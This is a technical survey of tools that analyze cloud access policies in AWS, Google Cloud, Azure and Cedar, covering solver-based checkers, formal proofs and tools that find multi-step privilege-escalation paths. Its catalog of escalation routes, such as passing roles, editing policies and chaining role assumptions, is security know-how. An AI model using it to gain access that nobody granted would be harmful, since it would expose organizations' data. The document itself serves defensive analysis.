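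A simulator could handle those values by testing one from each group that the policies treat alike, as Zelkova does when it counts addresses. This works well when the groups are easy to find, but they are harder to find when patterns overlap, like `dept*/user1.txt` and `dept1/user*.txt` in the earlier example. To test every group, the program would need a file name that matches both patterns and others that match only one. A program that can find such names for any set of patterns does much of what a string solver does.

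### The case for solvers

In 2018, AWS's researchers argued that checks of the policy text miss how statements interact and so can't establish what a policy does for all requests. Their example of the SQS queue is good evidence against a check that looks only for stars or for the presence of a condition. In a later blog post, AWS describes a public bucket whose owner fixed the problem by adding an explicit Deny and leaving the original Allow in place. A check that examined each statement separately would still have flagged the bucket.

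Simple checks make such mistakes in practice. A user of the code analyzer SonarQube complained on its maker's forum that the tool had flagged an encryption key's policy as public. The policy named a star as the principal, but a condition limited access to certain roles in the user's own account. In the thread, *Policies authorizing public access to resources are security-sensitive*, the person who replied confirmed that the analyzer ignored all conditions and advised the user to mark the issue as a false positive.

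Neither this case nor the SQS queue shows that a solver is necessary. SonarQube's developers could extend their tool to read conditions, and anyone who knows about ForAllValues can write a check for it. But whoever writes such checks has to think of each dangerous pattern in advance, so the checks can't easily rule out an overlooked combination. A solver searches all the requests in its model, including those that result from combinations nobody considered.

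Some companies need that assurance. The software company Stedi must be able to prove that its own accounts and staff can never access customer data, and it built its own system on Z3 to do this (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023, *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*).

Devireddy's point about specifications applies to both methods. A rule against stars is also a specification, though a crude one, and it too can pass a policy that gives the wrong person access by name. If most leaks come from requirements that nobody wrote down correctly, a company would gain more from improving them than from replacing a simple checker with a solver, but that wouldn't make the simple checker more accurate.

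### What a fair comparison would measure

Neither Backes and colleagues nor the abstract of Devireddy's talk reports how often each method gives the wrong answer on the same policies. A fair test would compare a solver with the best simple checker someone could write, one that accounts for conditions and Deny statements. SonarQube's former rule would be too easy to beat. Both tools should read the same documents and check the same requirement.

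A random sample of policies would show how the tools perform on ordinary work, but most of the policies would be easy and few would contain a serious mistake. So the test should also include policies that led to real exposures and policies written to deceive a checker.

Researchers need to count missed access, false alarms and unknown answers separately, because they have different consequences. They can't use the solver's answers as the standard of truth when the solver is one of the tools being compared. If the solver reports access that the simple checker missed, they can send the solver's example request to the real engine and see whether AWS allows it. If only the simple checker reports access, they would have to look for a request that confirms it, and failing to find one would not completely rule out the access.

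The comparison should also count the exposures that both tools miss because the requirement was wrong. A large number would support Devireddy's argument about specifications. The comparison should also include the work of keeping each tool up to date as AWS adds operators and policy types. Running time is probably less important, since Zelkova already finishes almost all queries in a fraction of a second.

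The same test result could lead companies to different decisions. If a simple checker missed dangerous access in one policy out of 100,000, a company with 500 policies would have about a 0.5% chance of being affected, and might reasonably accept that. AWS analyzes millions of policies a day, and at five million the checker would miss about 50 cases daily. Even a perfect score on a sample of policies wouldn't be enough for Stedi, because it wouldn't prove that the company's staff can never reach customer data.

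## What can be computed in other clouds and with independent tools?

Zelkova reads only AWS policies, and its source code isn't public (Stubbs, Padhy and colleagues, *CloudSec*, 2023). Companies and researchers have built their own tools to analyze policies in other clouds or to answer their own questions about AWS policies. Stedi, the software company that must keep its staff away from customer data, analyzes AWS policies with Z3. Quacky, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, counts the requests a policy allows. CloudSec, from the University of Texas at Austin, lets programmers analyze new kinds of policy without learning how solvers work. Google offers two tools for its own cloud, and Belshazaar expands wildcards in Microsoft Azure's permissions. Cedar Analysis works on Cedar, an open policy language that AWS designed to be easy to analyze.

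| Tool | Policies it reads | One request or all? | Across accounts or projects? | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stedi's analyzer | AWS identity-based policies and copies of organization-level ones | All | No | Solver |
| Quacky | One AWS, Azure or Google Cloud policy, or two to compare | All, up to a maximum length | No | Solver that counts |
| CloudSec | Permissions in Tapis, a platform for research computing | All | Not applicable | Solver |
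| Google's Policy Analyzer | Google Cloud allow policies | All grants that match a query | Yes, within an organization | Search |
| Google's Policy Troubleshooter | Google Cloud allow, deny and boundary policies | One | Yes, within an organization | Evaluation |
| Belshazaar | An Azure action pattern and its exceptions | All matching actions | No | Enumeration |
| Cedar Analysis | The Cedar policies of one application | All | Not applicable | Solver |

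### Stedi's analyzer

Jeon and colleagues wanted to show that only customers' own roles can read or change customer data. Stedi uses roles for everything and has no other identities, so the analyzer merges all the policies attached to a role into one large policy, R. It compares R with a test policy, T, that lists the sensitive access:

If T AND NOT R is unsatisfiable, the role has all the access in T ("allowed"). If T AND R is unsatisfiable, the role has none of it ("prohibited").

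When both formulas are satisfiable, the role has some of the access but not all, and the analyzer returns "inconclusive". In one run, T covered reading and writing any object in S3. The analyzer classed three roles as allowed, as the team expected, but it unexpectedly returned "inconclusive" for a fourth. That role could use every action starting with `s3:Get` on any resource, but it couldn't write. For Stedi's purpose, any result other than "prohibited" is a possible leak, but the analyzer doesn't report which part of the access an inconclusive role has, so someone has to work that out from the role's policies.

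A Stedi employee might also reach the data by taking on one role after another until they hold one in a customer's account. Stedi avoids searching for such chains by copying its organization-level policies into the customer's account and checking every role there, regardless of how an employee might reach it.

This still falls short of the proof Stedi needs. In January 2023 the analyzer ignored conditions and resource-based policies, though Jeon and colleagues planned to add both. If a bucket's policy gave access to a Stedi role in another account, the employee could reach the bucket without a role in the customer's account, and the analyzer wouldn't detect it. The analyzer also didn't read trust policies, which determine who can take on the customer's own roles.

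The analyzer is slower than Zelkova on difficult policies. Half of 1,000 randomly generated policies took less than 58 milliseconds, but the slowest took 12.6 seconds, and the team had seen other cases take a minute or more. One likely reason is that the analyzer turns every wildcard pattern into a regular expression, whereas Zelkova uses simpler operations such as "starts with" where it can.

### Counting the requests that a policy allows

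Zelkova can establish that one policy is more permissive than another, but not by how much. Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022) built Quacky to measure the difference, which they describe in *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies*. One of their motives was the breach at Capital One, a bank, where an attacker gained the use of a role with broad access to S3. They compare three policies that such a role might have had:

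| What the role may read | Number of possible objects |
|---|---|
| Anything | 2.50 × 10³⁶ |
| Anything in the bucket `firewall` | 1.05 × 10²⁰ |
| Two named files in that bucket | 2 |

The figures assume that names have at most 20 characters, drawn from a set of 66 letters, digits and symbols. In the second row, "firewall/" takes up nine characters and leaves 11 free, so the number of possible names is 1 + 66 + 66² + … + 66¹¹.

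Quacky translates a policy into a formula much as Zelkova does, but sends it to ABC, a solver that counts solutions. ABC builds an automaton that accepts exactly the strings that satisfy the formula, and counts the paths to an accepting state. A star matches infinitely many strings, so the count needs a maximum string length, which was 100 characters in most of the experiments. Quacky also excludes requests that can't occur, such as an action on the wrong type of resource.

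A mistake at AWS shows what the counts can and can't reveal. In December 2021, AWS added permissions to the policy that its automated support systems use, and accidentally included s3:GetObject, which allows reading files. A bot noticed the change and published it on GitHub. Several users objected, and AWS removed the permission. Eiers and colleagues ran Quacky on simplified versions of the policy:

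| Version of the policy | Actions | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 24 | 4.09 × 10¹³⁸ |
| After the change | 47 | 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| After AWS removed GetObject | 46 | 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| If AWS had removed DescribeJob instead | 46 | 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ |

The last two rows have the same count of actions but different counts of requests. Eiers and colleagues write that GetObject increased the policy's permissiveness by almost an order of magnitude, but their own figures show an increase of only about 25%. The corrected policy allows about 4 × 10⁶⁶ times as many requests as the original, presumably because some of the other new actions apply to objects, whose names can be much longer than bucket names.

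The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of danger, because it depends mostly on how many names are possible. Also, reading one file of passwords can do more harm than any number of requests for a bucket's settings. The count becomes more useful if the user gives Quacky a list of existing resources, so that it counts real files instead of possible names.

Companies rarely publish their access policies, so the Quacky paper tests the tool on 41 from AWS's help forums, where people post policies that they can't get to work, and on hundreds more made by modifying these. The *Quacky* repository now lists support for Google Cloud as well as AWS and Azure. *Quantitative Policy Repair for Access Control on the Cloud* (2023), by three of the researchers behind Quacky, uses the same method to repair policies that are too permissive. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language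 Models* (2025) applies it to a pair of policies, counting the requests that each allows and the other doesn't.

### Other policies and offline evaluation

Users of the CloudSec library describe a type of policy as a list of parts, such as a user, a file path and an action, and specify which parts can contain wildcards. CloudSec then writes the formulas and sends them to the solver Z3 or cvc5. Stubbs and colleagues used it on Tapis, a platform that thousands of researchers use to manage data and run computations. Tapis itself can check whether a particular user may open a particular file, but it can't analyze a whole set of permissions at once.

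For one project, CloudSec generated more than 3,000 policies from Tapis's records. It then proved that only users with a specific administrative role could read or write files in a protected directory, and that the public could see only result files with names ending in ".png".

The team needed both solvers for such proofs because each failed on some easy problems. Z3 hung trying to prove that `/*` covers everything that `/sys1*` does, but cvc5 proved it. In another test, a user could do anything in his home directory except send two kinds of request that change data. cvc5 hung trying to prove that he could read two particular files there, but Z3 proved it. Stubbs and colleagues listed applying CloudSec to AWS as future work.

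Other independent tools evaluate policies without a solver. *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (Parisel, 2025) mentions that Kerber, who presented the simulator in *Trust Issues*, has released IAM Lens, which evaluates AWS policies offline. A team can use an offline evaluator to test a policy change without touching its live accounts, but like the simulators described earlier, it can't check every possible request.

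### Grants that pass down a hierarchy

Google Cloud arranges resources in a tree. An organization contains folders, folders contain projects, and projects contain resources such as storage buckets. Both grants and caps on permissions pass down this tree, whereas only caps pass down the tree of an AWS organization.

Google and Azure also use "role" differently from AWS. Their roles are named lists of permissions, which Azure calls role definitions, and principals can't assume them as identities the way they can with AWS roles. Google Cloud's closest equivalent to an AWS role is a service account, an identity for programs that other principals can impersonate if they have permission.

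Suppose that Ana's company moves its payroll files to a Google Cloud project inside a folder called Finance. An administrator gives Ana a list of permissions on the folder that includes reading files. She can now read the payroll files, although neither the bucket's policy nor the project's policy mentions her. She can also read the files in any project that someone later creates in that folder. The rule for grants is:

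> granted = an allow policy on the resource, or on anything above it in the tree, gives the permission to the principal or to a group that contains the principal

An analyzer therefore needs the tree and the group memberships as well as the policies. But these are finite lists, so a program can look up the relevant grants without a solver.

Policy Analyzer performs this kind of search. According to Google Cloud's *Policy Analyzer overview*, a user specifies some combination of principals, permissions and resources, and the tool lists the matching grants. Each query is scoped to a project, a folder or the whole organization, and the tool reads only the policies attached at that level or below. If an auditor limits the query to the payroll project, Ana doesn't appear, because her grant is on the folder above. This limit is easy to overlook in Google's web console, which automatically sets the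 scope to whatever project, folder or organization the auditor is managing.

Policy Analyzer also doesn't account for deny policies or principal access boundary policies, which limit the resources that a principal can reach, so it may list people whose access another policy blocks. It can miss people who do have access, because it doesn't check access control lists in Cloud Storage, Google's equivalent of S3, or the separate permission system of Google Kubernetes Engine, a service for running applications. For example, the results will omit someone who can read a file only because of an access control list.

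The tool can evaluate some conditions on the resource's attributes and, if the user supplies a time, on the date and time. When it can't evaluate a condition, it still lists the grant and marks it "conditional". It can replace groups with their members, but only up to 1,000 per group, so its list of individuals may be incomplete. An option available outside the web console adds the principals who can impersonate a service account that has access, which is a first step towards finding transitive access.

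According to Google Cloud, Policy Troubleshooter takes allow, deny and principal access boundary policies into account, but it checks only whether one principal can access one resource. An administrator could use Policy Analyzer to list the people who might be able to delete a bucket, then check each of them with Policy Troubleshooter. Google also has an analyzer for organization policies. Outside Google, *Model Checking Access Control Policies* (2023) applies a general verification technique to Google Cloud's policies, following guidelines from the US standards institute NIST.

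### Wildcards in Azure

An Azure administrator grants access by assigning a role definition to a principal at a certain scope, which is a path in Azure's hierarchy. Eiers and colleagues' translation treats a resource as covered if it lies below that path. Scopes can't contain wildcards, so for a simplified path the test for inheritance is just:

> r starts with "/finance/payroll/"

Azure role definitions are harder to read because their actions can contain wildcards. A definition lists allowed actions and exceptions, called NotActions, which Azure subtracts from the allowed actions. An exception isn't an explicit deny, so if Ben has two roles and only one excludes deletion, the other can still let him delete things.

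Parisel writes that in 2025 Azure's web portal and programming interfaces gave security teams little help finding out exactly which actions a wildcard covers. A wildcard can also grant more over time without anyone editing the role definition, because Microsoft adds actions that match it. Parisel's program Belshazaar solves the first problem by comparing a pattern with Microsoft's published list of actions, which had 15,481 entries on June 6, 2025, and removing the exceptions. For example, `Microsoft.AAD/*` without its read and delete actions leaves five actions.

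Microsoft's built-in role definitions use wildcards in fairly predictable places, but customers can put one in the middle of a word. Parisel tested how far such patterns can reach. One of the patterns in the study is `Microsoft.Aut*s/delete`. It matches both of these actions:

```text
Microsoft.Authorization/classicAdministrators/delete
Microsoft.Automation/automationAccounts/certificates/delete
```

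The first concerns administrators' access and the second certificates for automated tasks. They belong to different "resource providers" (Azure's term for its services), and their names share only the first level, "Microsoft". Parisel measures a pattern's reach by the number of levels its two least related actions share, so this pattern scores 1. A score of 2 means that all matching actions belong to the same provider, and higher scores mean a narrower pattern.

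For each of the 15,481 actions, the program created 40 patterns by replacing a random part of the name with a star. It excluded obvious cases, such as `Microsoft.*`, by requiring at least three characters between "Microsoft." and the star. A genetic algorithm then searched for patterns with a wider reach. In each of ten rounds, it kept the better half of the patterns and made new ones by shifting the ends of the section that the star replaced. The whole search took about three and a half hours on a desktop computer.

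For about half of the actions, the search found a pattern that reached across providers. Nearly all the rest had a pattern that scored 2, and fewer than 3% had a best score of 3 or more. The search didn't try every pattern, so the true share that can reach across providers may be higher. Parisel looked for the worst pattern for each action and didn't examine customers' role definitions, so the result shows that wildcards in Azure are easy to misuse, but not how often people misuse them. It also doesn't account for scopes or conditions, and a broad pattern matters less if it applies to a single test server.

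Parisel's earlier *Scoring Azure permissions with metric spaces* (2025) ranks principals by the strength of their permissions and scores how widely their data access extends across an organization.

### A language designed for analysis

All these tools have to work with existing policy languages. AWS created a new one, Cedar, which developers use to control access within their own applications, such as who can edit a document or comment on a photo. Access to AWS resources such as S3 buckets still depends on the policies described earlier, not on Cedar.

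Each Cedar policy either permits or forbids requests. As in AWS, a request is allowed only if at least one permit policy matches it and no forbid policy does. The developer writes a schema that lists the types of users and resources, their attributes, and the actions that apply to them. The schema rules out many impossible requests, such as an action on the wrong type of resource, before the solver starts.

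Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, explain how they limited the language so that a solver can, in principle, always reach an answer:

| Limit in Cedar | How it helps |
|---|---|
| No general loops | Every policy becomes a formula of limited size |
| Text patterns can use only the star | The solver doesn't need full regular expressions |
| Policies can multiply a number only by a constant | The solver doesn't have to multiply two unknown numbers |
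| No type of user or resource is a subtype of another | Each type has its own simple representation in the formula |

These limits make some rules impossible to write. For example, a policy can check whether Ana is on a list of editors, but it can't search the list for someone who meets other criteria. Rego, the language of the widely used Open Policy Agent, is more flexible. It is based on Datalog, a language for logical rules, and no program can decide for every pair of Datalog programs whether they are equivalent. Cutler and colleagues conclude that an analyzer for Rego would be difficult to build.

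Cedar also guards against the missing-value problems seen with AWS's IfExists and ForAllValues. Its validator rejects a policy that uses an optional attribute without first checking that it is present.

### Reasoning about every possible hierarchy

Users and resources in Cedar can belong to groups, which can belong to larger groups. Cedar Analysis treats group membership as unknown, just as Zelkova treats the request as unknown, so its conclusions hold however membership changes. For example, it can check that no intern can create a task list, whoever the interns are. Google's Policy Analyzer, by contrast, looks up the groups that exist today.

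This creates a new source of false alarms. Suppose that a policy applies only if team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. No real hierarchy contains such a circle, so the policy never applies, but a solver that can choose any membership will invent one. It needs two extra rules:

> No group belongs to itself.
>
> If A belongs to B, then A also belongs to every group that B belongs to.

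The circle now leads to a contradiction. A belongs to B, and B belongs to A, so by the second rule A belongs to itself, which the first rule forbids.

Stating these rules for every possible group would make the problem undecidable, so the solver might never finish. Cutler and colleagues therefore state them only for the users, groups and resources that the policies refer to, here just A and B. The solver might still create a circle among other groups, but those groups can't affect the decision. When the solver returns a counterexample, the analyzer empties the memberships of those groups so that the example describes a possible hierarchy.

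### What Cedar Analysis checks

Cedar Analysis compares two sets of policies and returns one of the same four results as Zelkova. It can also find conditions that no request can meet, actions that the policies always deny, and permits that have no effect because another permit already covers them or a forbid blocks them.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives an example from a photo-sharing application. The original policy lets people view their own photos and any public image. A developer splits it into three simpler policies: owners may view their photos, anyone may view images, and nobody may view private files. In logical terms, the two versions are:

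```text
original = owner OR (image AND NOT private)
new      = (owner OR image) AND NOT private
```

The tool reports that the new version is less permissive than the original. The two differ when the owner asks for a private photo, because the forbid now blocks the owner too. If the developer removes the forbid and instead excludes private files from the permit for images, the tool proves that the revised version is equivalent to the original.

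Other researchers have begun to build on these checks. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes a system for generating Cedar policies. Many requirements can also be written as Cedar policies, so the system can compare them with the policies it generates.

### Proofs about the analyzer

AWS's proofs about Cedar cover more than the translation into formulas. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) presents Lean proofs that five analyses are sound and complete. They check whether a set of policies denies every request, whether it allows every request, whether one set allows every request that another does, whether two sets are equivalent, and whether two sets allow no request in common. Torlak says that Zelkova's translation is sound but not complete, so it can raise false alarms, but that the same proof method could probably work for it.

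The proofs took about 500 hours and run to nearly 22,000 lines, roughly ten times the length of the programs they verify. Most of this work went into the shared translator. Once it was finished, writing the five analyses and proving them correct took one working day. A demonstration tool built from the analyses found possible mistakes in three of the eight example applications published by Cedar's developers.

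The guarantee assumes that the solver is correct, because the proofs don't cover it. It also assumes that the application supplies data about every user, group and resource that the policies mention, in the form the schema requires. If some of this data is missing, a policy may produce an error that the analysis didn't account for.

The Cedar engine that decides real requests is also separate from the programs in the proofs, and is written by hand in Rust. AWS nevertheless writes in its announcement that the results exactly match how policies will behave in production. AWS uses large numbers of random inputs to test the engine against the Lean version, which *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes as the language's specification. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026), which presents a rival system, argues that Cedar's method moves the need for trust elsewhere without removing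 it.

By 2024 this testing had uncovered nearly two dozen bugs, but it can't rule out others. AWS's own analysis service also runs a Rust translation of the analyzer and tests it daily against the Lean original. The open-source command-line tool runs the Lean version, so the proofs apply more directly to its results than to those of the AWS service.

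## Which routes to a resource does a per-request answer leave out?

The analyzers described so far look for a single allowed request. But someone who can't read a bucket may be able to take on a role that can. There are therefore two different questions about a principal and a resource:

A per-request analysis checks whether the engine would allow any request by a given principal for a given resource. It leaves out routes that take several steps, where a sequence of allowed steps starts with the principal and ends in access to the resource.

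The answer to the first question can be "no" while the answer to the second is "yes". *Leveraging AI Planning For Detecting Cloud Security Vulnerabilities* (2024), which presents a tool for finding multi-step attacks, calls this a key limitation of Zelkova and similar tools, which analyze only an organization's current state.

### Three roles in two accounts

Suppose account 111 has two roles, Tester and Deployer. Account 222 has a role named Curator and the Photo bucket from the earlier example.

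| Role | What its identity-based policy allows | Whom its trust policy admits |
|---|---|---|
| 111/Tester | Taking on Deployer | The company's testers |
| 111/Deployer | Taking on Curator | Tester |
| 222/Curator | Reading objects in Photo | Deployer |

The bucket has no policy of its own and doesn't need one, because Curator belongs to the same account. No policy gives Tester access to Photo, so an analyzer that combines all these policies will correctly report that Tester can't read it.

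To find transitive access, we can draw a graph with a node for each principal and an edge from p to q whenever p can act as q. Each edge here is the answer to a per-request question, namely whether the engine would allow p's request to take on role q. The closure of Tester is the smallest set that contains Tester and every principal that some member of the set can act as. A program can compute it in rounds:

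> R₀ = {Tester}
>
> Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ and every principal that some member of Rₙ can act as

| Round | New member | Can the new member read Photo? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tester | No |
| 1 | Deployer | No |
| 2 | Curator | Yes |
| 3 | None, so the search stops | |

Tester can therefore reach Photo by taking on two roles in turn. This takes three requests, two to take on the roles and one to read the object, whereas delegation between accounts happens within a single request.

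The search is easy. Every round adds at least one principal or ends the search, so n principals take at most n rounds. Finding the edges is more work. An organization with 70,000 users and roles has about 4.9 billion ordered pairs of principals, although the program can rule out many of them as soon as it reads the trust policies.

Access Analyzer can report parts of this path. With the organization as its scope, the internal analysis should list Curator as a reader of Photo. If the owner of account 222 chooses that account as the zone of trust, the external analysis should report that Deployer can take on Curator, since roles are among the resources it covers. But AWS gives the external analysis no information about users and roles in outside accounts, so it can't report Tester. An administrator who approves both findings may not realize that the approved access also lets Tester read the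 photos.

### What lets one principal act as another

Taking on a role is the most direct way to act as another principal, but other permissions can have the same effect.

Someone who creates a server or a function on AWS can choose a role for it to run under, which AWS calls passing a role. The code then has that role's permissions. If a developer can pass a powerful role to a function and also write the function's code, the developer effectively has the role's permissions, even if the role's trust policy doesn't admit the developer. This kind of edge depends on several answers at once:

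> p can act as q if p may pass q to a service AND p may run code in that service AND q's trust policy admits the service

A per-request analyzer can check each part, but its developers have to know that the parts belong together.

If a function already runs under a role, someone who can change its code doesn't need to pass a role. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025), which presents a public catalog of such routes, puts these cases in a separate category because they depend on what already exists in the account. Permission to change functions opens no route if there are no functions, if none of them has a role, or if nothing ever runs the changed code. An analyzer that reads only the policies can't tell whether the route works, so it must either assume that it does, which causes false alarms, or ignore it and perhaps miss real access.

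The main kinds of edge are:

| Permission | How it gives the holder more access |
|---|---|
| Taking on a role | The holder receives a session with the role's permissions |
| Passing a role to a service | Code that the holder controls runs with the role's permissions |
| Changing existing code | The code already runs under a role that somebody else chose |
| Managing credentials | The holder can sign in as another user |
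| Managing groups | The holder can join a group that has more permissions |
| Editing policies | The holder can grant permissions that nobody had given before |

Hu, Khurshid and colleagues (2023) looked for such routes systematically in *TAC*, reviewing the documentation of more than 14,000 AWS operations and grouping the relevant ones into 219 templates. Each template lists a type of entity that has permissions, a type that can receive them, and the operations that connect the two. In 149 of the templates, a principal gets an AWS service to change another entity's permissions. For example, a service that sets up infrastructure from a configuration file can also replace the role that a function runs under. Permissions to use such a service are easy to overlook because their names suggest deployment, not access control.

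### Steps that change the graph

Taking on a role doesn't change the policies, so the graph stays the same throughout the search. Editing a policy, however, can add or remove edges.

*Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) gives an example with two departments. A bucket's policy lets only roles in the first department read its files and explicitly denies everyone else. The second department has an administrator role that can manage any role in that department except itself. When the analysis begins, no path through the existing roles leads from this administrator to the bucket. But the administrator can create a new role and give it any permissions, including permission to remove the bucket's policy and, with it, the Deny that protects the files.

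Steps can also take permissions away. A principal might attach a policy that allows something new but denies something it could do before. Shevrin and Margalit therefore argue that AWS permissions aren't monotonic, meaning that one step in an attack can interfere with another. In the search that started with Tester, the set of roles only grew, so the program never had to recheck an earlier result. With policy edits, the program has to track which policies are in force at each point. Shevrin and Margalit's model gives each policy three states (original, updated and deleted), so twenty policies have about 3.5 billion combinations of states.

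### Why no program can answer every case

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no program can answer the second question for every possible permission system. They represent permissions as an access matrix, with a row for each subject (such as a user or a running program) and a column for each object (such as a file). In one of their examples, Sam owns two files and has shared both with Joe:

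| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

A system also has a fixed list of commands that change the matrix. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, this command lets an owner share a file:

```text
confer_read(owner, friend, file):
    if "own" is in the cell (owner, file)
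    then enter "read" into the cell (friend, file)
```

A matrix is "unsafe" for a right if some sequence of commands can add that right to a cell that lacks it. Owners can usually share their own files, which would make nearly every matrix unsafe, so Harrison and colleagues recommend removing trusted subjects from the matrix before testing for safety.

Their proof shows that a permission system can imitate any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

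| Turing machine | Permission system |
|---|---|
| A cell of the tape | A subject |
| The order of the cells | Each subject owns the next one |
| The symbol in a cell | A right that the subject has over itself |
| The machine's position and current state | Another right, held by the subject at that position |
| One move of the machine | One command |
| A new cell at the end of the tape | A new subject |

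The machine's final state is also a right, which a command can enter into the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. A program that could always determine whether a matrix is safe could therefore also determine whether any given Turing machine will reach its final state. No program can do this for every Turing machine, so the safety question is undecidable.

With some restrictions, a program can always find the answer:

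| Restriction on the system | Difficulty of the safety question |
|---|---|
| None | Undecidable |
| Nobody can create subjects or objects | PSPACE-complete |
| Each command makes only one change | NP-complete |
| One particular system by Jones, Lipton and Snyder | Takes time proportional to the system's size |

The textbook chapter *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* describes the last of these results, which also dates from 1976. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that systems whose commands make only one change are unrealistic. Even creating a file and making its creator the owner takes two changes.

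Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found an error in the original proof that the safety problem is NP-complete for systems with one change per command. The proof assumed that deleting rights never matters, but under the original paper's definition of safety, a leak occurs if Joe loses the right to read a file and then gets it back. Tripunitara and Li corrected the proof and confirmed the result. They also proved that it is undecidable whether a particular subject can gain a particular right to a particular object, which is closer to what a bucket's owner wants to know. Other researchers had stated this result, but Tripunitara and Li knew of no earlier proof.

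It may still be possible to prove a particular AWS account safe, because these results concern arbitrary sets of commands and AWS's own set may be easier to analyze. Real systems also limit how many objects people can create, which makes safety decidable in principle, though Harrison and colleagues warn that such a limit doesn't make it easy to decide.

An analyzer can avoid much of the difficulty by overestimating access. It can assume that anyone who can edit a policy will grant as much as possible, that permissions are never lost once gained, and that a Deny has no effect if an attacker could remove it. One imaginary role can stand for all the roles that people might create. The set of permissions then only grows, so the search must end. If the search finds no path, there is none in the model, but some of the paths it finds may be false alarms.

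### Tools that search for paths

PMapper, originally from the security company NCC Group, applies the graph search to an account's users and roles. According to *Principal Mapper (PMapper)*, a description of the tool for the DEF CON security conference, each query first checks the chosen principal and then every principal it can reach. The tool also marks administrators and looks for other principals that can become administrators. Fennerr's *Principal Mapper* gives the example of a user who can't read a file but can launch a server that can. PMapper finds the edges with its own simulation of AWS's rules rather than a solver. Version 1.1.0 added support for SCPs and access between accounts, according to NCC Group's *Tool Release Principal Mapper v1.1.0 Update*.

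WithSecure Labs' *IAMGraph* combines a solver with a graph. It uses the policy analyzer IAMSpy to find which roles can take on which others, and stores the results in a graph database, where users can search for paths across hundreds of accounts. IAMSpy is based on the solver Z3, like several tools in earlier sections.

AWS has built a similar system, Security Invariants, for reviewing its own services before launch. *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes how Zelkova determines which resources can access which others, and how a second program, Apache Jena, searches the resulting graph for arrangements that break AWS's security rules. In the paper's example, role R1 can assume R2, R2 can assume R3, and R3 can attach policies to R1. Each permission might be reasonable on its own, but together they let R1 make itself an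 administrator.

The system can analyze more than 600 million resources in 24 hours. The teams that received its findings marked 7.0% of them as not useful: 5.2% because another safeguard already dealt with the problem, 1.7% because they concerned test resources, and 0.1% because they were wrong. These figures also include checks for missing logs and encryption, so they don't measure how accurately the system finds paths. They also don't measure how many paths it missed, because the teams reviewed only what it reported.

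Shevrin and Margalit use model checking, which explores the possible states of a system, to search for paths. They translate the policies and the effects of AWS actions into a formula. A solver looks for a one-step path to the target, then a two-step path, and so on.

String comparisons made the analysis slow, so a new version replaced each one with a Boolean variable. On a test with a five-step path, the new version took less than 40 seconds for each of five accounts, while the version with strings failed to finish within 20 minutes on any of them.

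A security team at a large financial institution tried the tool on about 100 accounts that weren't yet in production. The team asked 141 questions, such as who could read files in a certain bucket, and the tool found paths for 99 of them. About 60% of the paths had only one step, and some of these were intended. Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half of the findings needed fixing. In one case, a Deny had no effect because someone had apparently copied the policy from another account without changing the account number.

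For the other 42 questions, the tool found no path of ten steps or fewer. This doesn't rule out longer paths, because the researchers left out the part of the method that could prove there are none. Their model also covers only the actions they knew an attacker could use. It ignores firewalls, so some of the paths the tool finds may not work in practice, although the researchers found no such cases in this trial.

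Hu and Khurshid's tool, TAC, applies the graph search to permissions. If A(e) is the set of permissions that an entity e has, the tool repeats this step until nothing changes:

> new A(e) = A(e) and the permissions of every entity whose permissions currently pass to e

TAC then uses the 219 templates to search for operations that would open new connections. Hu and Khurshid report that TAC found every escalation that the other tools in their tests missed, including some in real companies' accounts. Most of their test cases come from a set of 2,500 that they built with the help of language models. These cases follow documented techniques, so they don't test whether TAC would find undocumented routes.

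All these tools need a copy of the policies, but a security tester may have only a few users' credentials, each of which reveals part of the picture. Ana's credentials might show which roles exist, while Ben's show what the roles can do. A tool that examines Ana and Ben separately could miss a path that depends on both pieces of information. *SkyEye* (Nguyen, Ho and To, 2025) combines what several principals can see and then follows chains of roles. The evidence for its advantage is limited, since its developers devised and weighted the 22 test scenarios themselves. SkyEye may also miss a path if none of the available credentials allow reading the relevant policies.

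### How many routes the tools know

A graph search can find only routes made of edges on its list. Datadog Security Labs cataloged 65 escalation routes and found 27 (42%) that none of the open-source tools it evaluated could detect.

In April 2026, haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (2026) compared five tools on an account with 57 deliberate weaknesses. The author maintains one of the tools, cloud-audit, and took 25 of the test routes from its own catalog. The other 32 come from an independent collection and allow a fairer comparison:

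| Tool | All 57 routes | The 32 independent routes |
|---|---|---|
| cloud-audit | 53 | 28 |
| Prowler | 37 | 31 |
| Cloudsplaining | 20 | 20 |
| PMapper | 19 | 14 |
| CloudFox | 4 | 1 |

The only independent route that Prowler missed was a chain of three role assumptions, which PMapper and CloudFox both reported. Prowler mostly checks individual policies for dangerous permissions, so it can detect many kinds of edge without following a path. PMapper follows paths but detects fewer kinds of edge. Its last release was in January 2022, and it doesn't work with current versions of Python.

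cloud-audit missed the same chain on purpose. The chain starts with a user who is already an administrator, and the tool doesn't report paths for administrators because they have nothing to gain. Some of the differences between the tools therefore reflect decisions about what is worth reporting.

The test also casts doubt on the claim in Hu and Khurshid's comparison that PMapper covers no routes that depend on running code. PMapper detected several routes in which code runs under a more powerful role.

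The list of known routes is still growing. Conference Intel's *Discovering New AWS Privilege Escalation Paths with an AI-Driven Workflow* (2026) reports that the penetration tester Seth Art found 17 new ones with the help of AI. A tool that reported no path in an account before this discovery might report one now, even if the account hasn't changed.

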